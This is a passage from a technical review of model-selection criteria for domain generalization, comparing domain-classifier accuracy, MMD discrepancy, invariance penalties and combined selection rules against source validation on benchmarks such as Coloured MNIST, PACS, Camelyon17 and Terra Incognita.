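They split domain distinguishability in a similar way, using three measures of how far a linear domain classifier exceeds chance. The classifier separates the training environments in the first measure, the training environments and unseen domains together in the second, and that combined set within each class in the third. A developer without data from the unseen domain can compute only the first.

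Galstyan and colleagues prove two propositions, assuming that class proportions are the same in every domain. The first is the result, mentioned earlier, that if one head classifies every domain perfectly, including the unseen one, then matching features overall across those domains also matches them within each class. The second is that a model with no training errors makes no errors in the unseen domain if its features match within each class across all the domains. This follows because the head classifies every training example of a class correctly, and examples of that class in the unseen domain have the same distribution of features. Both propositions require a match with the unseen domain, and the paper's experiments show that a match among the training environments alone is not enough.

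They used a different version of Coloured MNIST from Arjovsky and colleagues. It has three digits as its classes and five environments, and in each environment every digit has its own randomly chosen colour. Colour therefore identifies the digit perfectly within each environment, but the colours differ between environments. They used three environments for training, one as an unseen validation domain and one as a test domain.

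Nearly every method, including ERM, learned features that a linear classifier could not use to tell the training environments apart. Yet the methods' error in the validation domain was usually above 80%, worse than the 67% expected from guessing among three equally common digits. Underfitting and inseparability contributed almost none of this error, so the features still distinguished the digits within each domain. The errors came from misalignment and the choice of head. A developer using domain-classifier accuracy on the training environments would have given almost all of these failing models an excellent score.

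Distinguishability was more informative when it included the validation domain. Its correlation with error on that domain was 0.4 to 0.5 for most methods and 0.52 for CORAL. These correlations were calculated across checkpoints from successive epochs at several penalty weights, so many of the checkpoints are closely related.

The exception was a method that uses a kernel measure called HSIC to penalize statistical dependence between the features and the environment. With a penalty weight near 1, its features matched across all the domains, including the unseen ones, and its error was 9% in both training and the test domain. With larger weights, the representation collapsed and training error rose. Galstyan and colleagues attribute this method's correlation of only 0.05 to the collapse, because the collapsed models were inaccurate even though their features also matched across domains.

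On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, the distinguishability of the domains showed no correlation with error in the validation hospital. Distinguishability was almost the same when measured on the training hospitals alone as on the training and validation hospitals together, so the value a developer can compute from the training hospitals would probably not have tracked error either. In all three CORAL runs that differed only in their random seed, the domains became harder to distinguish by the end of training, but generalization did not improve.

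But Camelyon17 is a hard test for any criterion. Galstyan and colleagues found essentially no correlation there between accuracy in the validation hospital, which was also unseen in training, and accuracy in the test hospital. On their Coloured MNIST, the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.31 for DANN to 0.98 for the HSIC method. Distinguishability's failure on Camelyon17 therefore doesn't show that it is worse than the alternatives there.

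### Stronger alignment among the training environments

The most direct test of discrepancy among training environments is the PACS experiment by Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, where the heaviest penalty gave the lowest within-class discrepancy and the worst accuracy. The full results also include the accuracy of a within-class domain classifier:

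| Penalty weight | Discrepancy | Domain-classifier accuracy | Accuracy in unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

Both criteria fell with each increase in the weight, and at a weight of 10 the domain classifier's accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among three environments. Accuracy in the unseen domain rose by 2.5 points at a weight of 0.01 and then dropped to 16.1%, barely above the 14% expected from guessing among PACS's seven classes. Spearman's rho with unseen-domain accuracy, calculated from the table, is +0.70 for both criteria, because they rank the six models identically. Rho should be negative if lower discrepancy and lower domain-classifier accuracy indicate better generalization.

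Requiring a minimum source accuracy would very probably exclude the model with a weight of 10. Without that model, rho is still +0.45, and the model with a weight of 1 has the lowest discrepancy, although it was 5.1 points less accurate than the model with no penalty. The size of the discrepancy predicted accuracy no better than its rank did. The discrepancy fell by half between weights of 0 and 0.001 with no change in accuracy, then by only a sixth between 0.01 and 1, while accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

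*Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why accuracy on unseen domains would peak at moderate alignment. Matching features too closely loses label information, and the amount lost sets a minimum on how much the training loss must increase. This problem is worse when some environments contain hard examples or outliers, because the features that match across all environments may then carry little label information. The paper suggests that using features from an intermediate stage of alignment may reduce an upper bound on error in the unseen domain. This agrees with the PACS results but doesn't help a developer find the right stage, since neither discrepancy nor domain-classifier accuracy changed distinctively at the peak.

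The sweep is a limited test of model selection because it covers only one split and six penalty weights, and the penalty acted directly on the discrepancy that Nguyen and colleagues then measured. Models that differ in their random seed or learning rate might show a different pattern.

In another comparison from the same study, lower discrepancy went with higher accuracy. The proposed network has several experts and a router that selects which classes and pairs of environments each expert should align. On the cases selected by this network, its discrepancy on held-out PACS data was 0.096, against an average of 0.235 for two control networks, one that aligned all cases and one that aligned a random selection. This measurement favored the proposed network because it covered only cases that network had chosen. Accuracy in the unseen domains averaged 90.9% for the proposed network and about 87%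 for both controls. A network with the same architecture and no alignment averaged 89.1%, so aligning all cases or a random selection was worse than aligning none.

The number of environments can also affect how much alignment is too much. Nguyen and colleagues trained CORAL on rotated and coloured digits, keeping the total amount of training data fixed, and tested it on a domain where colour had no relation to the label. With seven training environments, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 barely changed accuracy (68.5% vs. 68.9%). With 17 environments, the same change lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 66.5%. These results compare penalty weights, not measured discrepancies, but they suggest that a discrepancy threshold found on one set of environments may not suit a larger one.

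### Accurate models whose features separate the domains

Galstyan and colleagues obtained good accuracy on an unseen hospital in the Camelyon17 dataset by training only a linear head on frozen features from a ResNet-50 network. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs with BYOL, a method that doesn't use labels. A classifier could easily distinguish the dataset's hospitals using these features. The first row of the table shows a network trained from scratch, for comparison. Spectral decoupling penalizes large logits.

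| Representation and training method | Error, validation hospital | Error, test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, ERM | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Frozen, ERM | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Frozen, ERM without weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Frozen, spectral decoupling | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Frozen, group DRO | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| Frozen, IRM | 14.7% | 8.1% |

When the network was trained from scratch, the hospitals became harder to distinguish, and inseparability began to vary widely. A developer who preferred low domain-classifier accuracy would therefore have favoured the network in the first row, whose error in the test hospital was almost four times that of the frozen network with the same training method. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, because the network trained from scratch also had a different architecture and no pretraining. Galstyan and colleagues call the causal link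 between invariance and poor features unclear.

Criteria computed from the representation also can't distinguish between models that differ only in the head. The five frozen models share one representation, so they have exactly the same MMD and domain-classifier accuracy, but their errors in the validation hospital range from 9.7% to 14.7%.

*Feature contamination* (2024) reports a similar contrast on PACS between a ResNet-50 trained with ERM on three domains and CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large set of captioned images. Examples from training and unseen domains were mixed in the ERM features but strongly separable in CLIP's, where linear domain classifiers made considerably fewer errors. The paper suggests, but does not show, that this separability contributes to CLIP's better performance on unfamiliar domains. CLIP was also trained on far more varied images, which could explain both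 its accuracy and its ability to distinguish a sketch from a photograph. Either way, choosing the representation with the lowest domain-classifier accuracy would reject CLIP.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) provides evidence in the other direction. It proposes LISA, a method that trains on blends of selected examples. The paper measures invariance by how well logistic regression can predict the domain from a model's logits, and by how much the distribution of logits within each class differs between domains. LISA's predictions were more invariant by these measures than those of the methods it was compared with. However, LISA's success on both robustness and invariance is only one favourable comparison, and it doesn't show that the measures could rank the other methods.

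Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, argue that a feature can be invariant without being useful for prediction. They propose evaluating features by whether they are necessary and sufficient for the prediction when the domain changes. They report better accuracy on multi-domain benchmarks.

Pathology researchers have tried a different correction, comparing the strength of the hospital signal with that of the class signal. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduces a *robustness index* based on each image's 50 nearest neighbours in feature space. The index is above one when those neighbours match the image more often by cancer type than by hospital. Of the pretrained models in the study, only Virchow2 scored above one, and features generally clustered more strongly by hospital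 than by cancer type. Unlike plain domain-classifier accuracy, such an index doesn't automatically improve when a model discards hospital and cancer information together.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates 20 pretrained models with a related measure, CRoMa. CRoMa ranked the models similarly on three benchmarks (rho of about 0.90 between datasets) and closely tracked how much classifiers built on the models' features relied on shortcuts. The 0.90 measures agreement between benchmarks, so it isn't comparable with the correlations between MMD and error. Shortcut reliance also only partly determines accuracy at a new hospital, where a model may fail because the tissue or staining is unlike anything in its training data.

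## Selection rules that combine these values with accuracy

Choosing models only by a low invariance penalty or discrepancy can favour one that has learned nothing. A rule that also considers accuracy or loss can reject such models, so it is a fairer test of whether these values help. A *weighted sum* adds the value to the loss, so a large enough improvement in one can offset a worse result in the other. A *filter* discards the candidates that do badly on one measure and ranks the rest by another. Either rule is worth using only if it picks more accurate models than source validation does. Outside Coloured MNIST, the most successful rule gained between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points per dataset on average, while another lost up to 9.7.

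### Adding a discrepancy to the validation loss

*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* selects the model with the lowest value of

$$0.8 \times \text{validation loss} + 0.2 \times \text{MMD}.$$

Before applying this formula, it sorts the checkpoints from each hyperparameter setting by validation loss and keeps only those between the 5th and 50th percentiles. This removes the worse half and the few with the lowest loss, which may have a large discrepancy, according to the paper.

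The paper tested the rule on 12 DomainBed algorithms, with 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm for each unseen domain. Averaging its results over the algorithms gives these accuracies in the unseen domains:

| Dataset | Source validation | Combined rule | Algorithms that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.4% | 84.0% | 7 of 12 | 2.0 points | 4.4 points |
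| VLCS | 78.0% | 78.5% | 8 of 12 | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Coloured MNIST | 10.2% | 11.4% | 9 of 12 | 5.4 points | 0.5 points |

The rule helped more algorithms than it hurt on each of the three datasets. On PACS, however, three large losses outweighed seven mostly small gains, and the average change across PACS and VLCS was only +0.05 points. On Coloured MNIST, the best selected model reached 15.6% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

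These results don't show what MMD contributed, because the rule also replaces accuracy with loss and excludes some checkpoints, and either change could alter the choice. Running the same rule with no weight on MMD would separate its effect from those of the other changes. The paper reports that results were robust for MMD weights between 0.1 and 0.3, but this would also happen if MMD rarely affected the choice.

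On Coloured MNIST, MMD should hardly matter. The shape-only model has a cross-entropy of 0.56, and the model that uses both shape and colour has 0.35. With these weights, the shape-only model is selected only if the other model's MMD is higher by about 0.85. But the two training environments have nearly the same overall mix of shapes and colours. For a representation with one ±1 feature for each cue, the squared MMD is therefore at most 0.0025 with any single Gaussian kernel and below 0.02 with the sum of seven. The small improvement in the table probably came from the other changes or from chance.

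Developers who use this rule have to choose the two weights without data from the unseen domain. The paper acknowledges that the best values may differ between datasets and leaves the choice open.

### The theorem behind the weighted sum

The paper justifies its rule with a theorem about a trade-off between loss and discrepancy. Let C(f, g) be the loss in the training data of a representation f with a fixed head g. Let D(f) be the divergence between the training data and the unseen domain in the joint distribution of features and labels. The theorem concerns the smallest divergence that is possible when the loss may not exceed Δ:

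$$T(\Delta) = \min_f D(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(f,g) \le \Delta.$$

The theorem states that T never increases as Δ grows, and that T is convex. Any constrained minimum has the first property, because loosening the limit on the loss can only add representations. Both properties hold even if T is flat. Suppose one feature predicts the label perfectly in every domain, and the class proportions never change. A representation that contains only this feature, with a suitable head, has both the lowest possible loss and zero divergence. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that minimizing loss and divergence at once is impossible.

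The proof of convexity mixes the joint distributions of inputs and features from two representations, then assumes that some third representation produces this mixture. A network that computes one fixed feature vector for each input generally can't produce the mixture, although a network that chose between the two representations at random could.

Even a real trade-off in T would be weak evidence about the selection rule, because D(f) involves the unseen domain and the labels, whereas the rule computes MMD between training environments without using the labels. Connecting the two requires the same assumption as before, that a small difference among training environments means a small difference from the unseen domain.

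### Estimating the weight from the candidate pool

*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* makes that assumption explicit and derives a selection rule from it. The rule compares environments within each class, one feature at a time. The *variation* of a feature φ is

$$V(\phi) = \max_{y}\,\max_{e,e'}\,\text{TV}\big(P_e(\phi \mid y),\,P_{e'}(\phi \mid y)\big),$$

where TV is total variation, so V is the largest difference between any two environments in any class. It runs from 0 to 1, and rescaling a feature doesn't change its true value.

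An *expansion function* s limits how much the variation can grow when new domains are included. If a feature has variation v across the training environments, its variation across all domains is at most s(v). The function must rise with v and approach zero as v does. This requirement applies only to *informative* features, whose distributions differ between classes by at least some amount δ in every training environment. For a network with a linear head and a suitable bounded loss, the paper then proves that

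$$\max_{\text{all domains}} R_e(f) - \max_{\text{training}} R_e(f) \le K\, s(V^{\sup}),$$

where K is a constant and $V^{\sup}$ is the largest variation of any weighted combination of the features, with the weights scaled to length 1. So if a suitable s exists, a model with low variation cannot do much worse in a new domain than in its worst training environment.

The guarantee depends on the expansion function s, which the developer doesn't know. For Coloured MNIST, according to the paper's appendix, s multiplies the variation by the ratio of the range of colour agreement across all domains to the range in training. With agreement rates of 90% and 80% in training and 10% in the unseen domain, the ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8. If the training rates were 90% and 89%, it would be 80. If the rate were the same in every training domain, no expansion function would exist.

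The paper also plotted about two million features from networks trained on OfficeHome, using data from the unseen domains. Some uninformative features barely varied in training but varied a lot elsewhere. When δ was at least 0.15, an expansion function could be drawn above all the remaining features. That isn't strong evidence, since a steep enough curve exists for any finite set of features whose variation in training isn't exactly zero. The useful information is how steep the curve has to be, which the developer can't measure without data from the unseen domain.

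The selection rule itself doesn't use s. It chooses the model with the highest value of

$$\text{Acc}(f) - r_0\,\bar V(f), \qquad r_0 = \frac{\text{standard deviation of Acc}}{\text{standard deviation of } \bar V},$$

where Acc is source validation accuracy and $\bar V$ is the average variation of the features. The standard deviations are taken over the candidates whose validation accuracy is within ten percentage points of the best. A model therefore has to be one standard deviation more accurate to make up for one standard deviation more variation. This removes the need to set a weight by hand, but it gives variation the same influence whether or not it is related to accuracy in the unseen domain. If variation were pure noise, the score's correlation with validation accuracy would be about 0.71.

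The paper trained 200 networks for each unseen domain, using ERM, CORAL, Mixup, group DRO and IRM with several hyperparameter settings. These are the accuracies of the selected networks, averaged over four unseen domains per dataset:

| Dataset | Source validation | Accuracy minus variation | Gain | Domains better, equal, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91% | 86.57% | 1.66 points | 4, 0, 0 |
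| OfficeHome | 67.09% | 68.09% | 1.00 points | 3, 0, 1 |
| VLCS | 75.69% | 76.32% | 0.63 points | 2, 2, 0 |

This is the best result for any of these rules on ordinary image benchmarks. The average gain over the 12 domains is 1.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.0 if the domains are treated as independent. But domains from the same dataset share most of their training data, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. More than half of the gain also comes from two domains, the art images in PACS and OfficeHome. The paper doesn't compare the rule with a random choice among models of similar validation accuracy. That comparison would show how much of the gain depends on variation.

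### Average variation and the worst combination

The bound uses the worst combination of features, while the rule uses the average over single features. The paper states that the average was good enough in practice. Its appendix gives an example meant to show why the bound needs the worst combination. In it, two features have means of (4, 4) for the positive class in one domain and (4, -4) in the other, with the signs reversed for the negative class. The appendix describes each feature's distribution as identical in the two domains, which is true when the classes are pooled. Within the positive class, however, the second feature's mean moves from 4 to -4, so its variation is almost 1.

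A different example does show the problem. Let the label y be +1 or -1, and let n be normal noise with variance 1. In the first domain the features are (y + n, n), and in the second they are (y + n, -n). Within each class, each feature has the same distribution in both domains, so the average variation is zero. A head that subtracts the second feature from the first recovers the label perfectly in the first domain but is only 69% accurate in the second.

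Averaging also causes trouble on Coloured MNIST. Take a pool with equal numbers of three kinds of model, and assume that each cue is a single feature:

| Model | Source accuracy | Average variation | Score | Accuracy in unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 0 | 0.750 | 75% |
| Colour only | 85% | 0.10 | 0.735 | 10% |
| Shape and colour | 85% | 0.05 | 0.792 | 10% |

The formula gives $r_0 = 1.15$. The rule correctly ranks the shape model above the colour model, but it selects the model with both cues, because the stable shape feature halves that model's average variation while its head still relies on colour. If the pool contained only two of the three kinds of model, with different accuracies and variations, $r_0$ would make their scores equal.

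In the paper's experiments on Coloured MNIST, trained networks with lower variation tended to be more accurate in the unseen domains, while those with higher validation accuracy tended to be less accurate there. This supports using variation to rank those networks, but whether the combined rule picks a good one still depends on the weight and on how the networks spread colour information across their features.

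### Balancing loss and penalty

Another way to combine measures is to specify the balance between them that a good model should have. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a selection rule called PAIR-s that does this. It gives each loss or penalty $L_i$ a weight $p_i$ and looks for a model that comes close to satisfying

$$p_1L_1 = p_2L_2 = \dots$$

Ideally, each weight is 1 divided by the value of $L_i$ for the desired model. If that model had a training loss of 0.56 and a penalty of 0.001, the weights would be 1.79 and 1,000, and both products would equal 1. For the colour-only model of Coloured MNIST, with a loss of 0.42 and a penalty of 0.0075, the products would be 0.75 and 7.5, so the rule would reject it. But a model with a loss of 1.12 and a penalty of 0.002 would also have equal products, even though both values are twice as high as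 the desired model's. The rule therefore also needs a limit on accuracy or loss, and Liu and colleagues describe PAIR-s as including a filter on validation accuracy.

Setting the weights exactly requires knowing the loss achievable with the stable features, which on Coloured MNIST means knowing how many labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest using earlier training to estimate upper limits for the losses, then giving the penalty slightly more weight.

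They tested PAIR-s with four training algorithms, including Fishr, which makes the variance of the gradients similar across environments. Each entry below gives the accuracy with source validation, then the accuracy with PAIR-s. The averages in the last column are calculated from their results.

| Training algorithm | Coloured MNIST, colour agrees 10% | Terra Incognita, worst location | Terra Incognita, average |
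|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 10.0%; 10.9% | 35.6%; 38.7% | 44.9%; 44.5% |
| Group DRO | 9.9%; 13.0% | 40.0%; 40.0% | 46.7%; 46.7% |
| IRMv1 | 9.9%; 24.2% | 35.6%; 37.0% | 44.9%; 41.1% |
| Fishr | 9.9%; 22.6% | 40.4%; 40.7% | 47.0%; 47.7% |

The gains of 14.3 points for IRMv1 and 12.7 for Fishr on Coloured MNIST are much larger than those from the MMD-based rule. They show that a penalty can improve selection when a shortcut varies between environments. However, the selected models are still far worse than guessing, and when Chen and colleagues held out either of the other two colour environments, models selected with the penalty did worse than those selected by source validation.

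Chen and colleagues emphasize accuracy in the worst domain, which rose or stayed the same in every case. But this measure doesn't reflect the losses on Terra Incognita, where accuracy with IRMv1 rose by 2.7 points at one camera location and fell by 8.0, 6.6 and 3.1 points at the other three. Each location was the unseen domain in a separate selection, so a developer facing one new location has no reason to care only about the worst of the four. The paper also reports gains on PACS, but these relied on validation accuracy from the test domain, which a developer in domain generalization wouldn't have.

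### Testing for invariance before comparing accuracy

A selection rule can use invariance as a filter, rejecting every model that fails an invariance test and then choosing the most accurate of the rest. This avoids trading accuracy against a penalty at a fixed rate. On Coloured MNIST, the rule can select the shape-only model because it rejects the colour-only model before comparing accuracy.

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen bounded the error rate of such tests in *invariant causal prediction* (2016). Their method uses measured variables instead of learned features. For every subset of the variables, it tests whether the label's distribution given that subset is the same in all environments. It keeps the subsets that pass at significance level α and returns only the variables that all of them contain. If the distribution given the label's direct causes is the same in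 all environments, the test rejects the set of direct causes with probability at most α, so with probability at least 1 - α, all the returned variables are direct causes.

The guarantee covers whether the selected variables are direct causes, but not how accurately they predict the label. In the skin cancer example, the training environments differ only in the mean of the first cause, and a subset of variables is invariant across them exactly when it includes this cause. With enough data, the method therefore returns the first cause alone. This is a direct cause, but when the shift is 3, a model that uses only this variable has a squared error of 11 in the unseen domain, compared with 1 for a model that uses both causes. The method also requires the developer to have measured the direct causes and to know that the environments don't change how the label depends on them. Neither condition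 is easy to check for a network trained on pixels.

A developer could still borrow the idea of a test for finished networks. On Coloured MNIST, a simple version asks whether a model's accuracy differs between the two training environments. The colour-only model is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. At the 5% significance level, the approximate chance of detecting this difference is:

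| Held-out examples per environment | Chance of rejecting the colour-only model |
|---|---|
| 50 | 29% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 200 | 81% |
| 400 | 98% |

If the test misses the difference, the colour-only model stays in the pool and is then selected for its accuracy. A lower significance level makes this more likely. It limits how often the rule rejects an invariant model, but keeping a model that isn't invariant is the greater danger here. With very large samples, the test can detect tiny differences that don't matter and may reject every network. Kostin and colleagues had a similar problem when none of their feature sets for gene expression passed.

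The developer could instead require evidence that a model is close to invariant, for example that its accuracy differs by less than five points between environments. The colour-only model would rarely pass. But the shape-only model, which is 75% accurate in both environments, would need about 1,300 held-out examples per environment for an 80% chance of passing. The developer would also have to know that five points is a safe limit. If differences can grow eightfold in a new domain, as they do for colour, a five-point difference in training could become 40 points.

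The same approach works with MMD if the developer keeps the models whose discrepancy is indistinguishable from zero. On Coloured MNIST, though, the developer would have to compare the environments within each class, because the colour-only model's marginal MMD is zero.

### Screening by accuracy first

The reverse order is to keep the models with nearly the best source accuracy and choose among them by a second criterion. This limits the harm a bad second criterion can do, at least in the training environments. It can't select the shape-only model on Coloured MNIST, but it suits the more common image benchmarks, where source validation works fairly well.

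Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that a second criterion could help. They looked at runs with at least three checkpoints within half a point of the best source accuracy. Among these checkpoints, source accuracy barely predicted accuracy in the unseen domain. The rank correlation between the two averaged -0.05 on OfficeHome, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita.

Their own second criterion uses two values, which they compute in each training environment and then average: the cross-entropy on held-out data and the calibration error for each class. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1 among the eligible checkpoints and pick the checkpoint whose larger value is smallest. This doesn't measure differences between environments. If a model were overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another, the rule would count both errors but not compare them. The criterion is still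 related to the IRMv1 penalty, which also compares confidence with correctness in each environment.

Liu and colleagues developed the criteria and the half-point limit on PACS, then applied them to 360 runs on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. Accuracy in the unseen domains rose by 0.21 points on average (95% interval -0.06 to +0.50). Cross-entropy fell by 0.030 (0.012 to 0.048), and calibration error also fell. The rule therefore improved the models' probabilities but didn't clearly improve their predictions. Limiting the loss of source accuracy also didn't prevent losses in the unseen domain. Of all 540 runs, including those on PACS, 76 had a chosen checkpoint that was at least one point less accurate there than the one chosen by source validation.

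In a separate experiment, they tested an invariance penalty in this role. They trained networks with V-REx and selected checkpoints by rules modelled on PAIR-s, using the V-REx penalty. The table gives average accuracy in the unseen domains over 36 runs per dataset:

| Selection rule | OfficeHome | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 57.44% | 79.79% | 41.74% |
| PAIR-s style, "iid-last10" version | 50.03% | 70.12% | 39.95% |
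| PAIR-s style, with validation filter | 57.44% | 80.00% | 41.39% |
| Cross-entropy and calibration error | 57.63% | 80.32% | 41.77% |

The version with a validation filter did almost as well as source validation, with an average difference of -0.05 points. The version without the filter lost between 1.8 and 9.7 points. The filter presumably prevented serious mistakes, but the penalty added no measurable benefit beyond it. Liu and colleagues note that they didn't reproduce PAIR's original training setup, and V-REx networks may be a hard test because training has already reduced the penalty in all of them.

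Averaging several checkpoints may also work better than choosing one. On OfficeHome, Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of several checkpoints from each run and recalculated the network's normalization statistics. This gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for source validation and 61.0% for their own selection rule.

### Rules tested on datasets that did not shape them

Most of these comparisons do not show whether a rule would work on a new dataset. Zaveri tested this directly, but with a rule that uses no MMD, invariance penalty or domain classifier. The rule takes the top 16 settings from source validation and reranks them by the mean minus the standard deviation of their leave-one-domain-out accuracies, with every class weighted equally. The standard deviation resembles the V-REx penalty, since both measure how much performance varies across environments. However, V-REx compares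 losses in environments the model trained on, whereas this rule compares accuracies in environments left out of training, with a new model trained for each.

The average gain of 0.097 points, which was not clearly different from zero, came from a change of +0.44 on Terra Incognita and -0.25 on SVIRO, a dataset of images from the rear seats of ten car models. The rule seems to have done worse when it departed further from source validation. Accuracy rose in five domains and fell in three when the rule chose a setting that source validation ranked second to eighth, and it fell in all six domains where the rule chose one ranked ninth to sixteenth. Zaveri noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is a reason to try a shorter list but not evidence that one works. A later comparison of lists of 2, 4 and 8 settings over all four image datasets in the study gave average changes of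 -0.24, -0.21 and -0.37 points.

The two datasets that Zaveri used to develop the rule show how much results can vary between benchmarks. For all 64 settings, these are the average rank correlations with accuracy in the unseen domain:

| Criterion | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 |

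Both leave-one-domain-out criteria ranked the settings better than source validation on OfficeHome but worse on VLCS, where subtracting the standard deviation lowered the correlation further. A researcher who tested only on OfficeHome could reasonably have concluded that source validation was the weakest of the three criteria.

Zaveri then simulated a developer choosing a selection rule by its results on other benchmarks. The candidates were source validation and nine rules based on the same leave-one-domain-out score. For each of four datasets, Zaveri picked the rule that had done best on the other three. Compared with source validation, the chosen rules changed accuracy by -1.86 points on VLCS, +0.20 on OfficeHome, +0.21 on Terra Incognita and -0.25 on SVIRO, an average of -0.43. Four datasets are too few for a firm estimate, and none of the rules used MMD or an invariance penalty. But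 the weighted sum with MMD and the rule based on feature variation have not passed a comparable test, and they would need to pass one before a developer could rely on their average gains.
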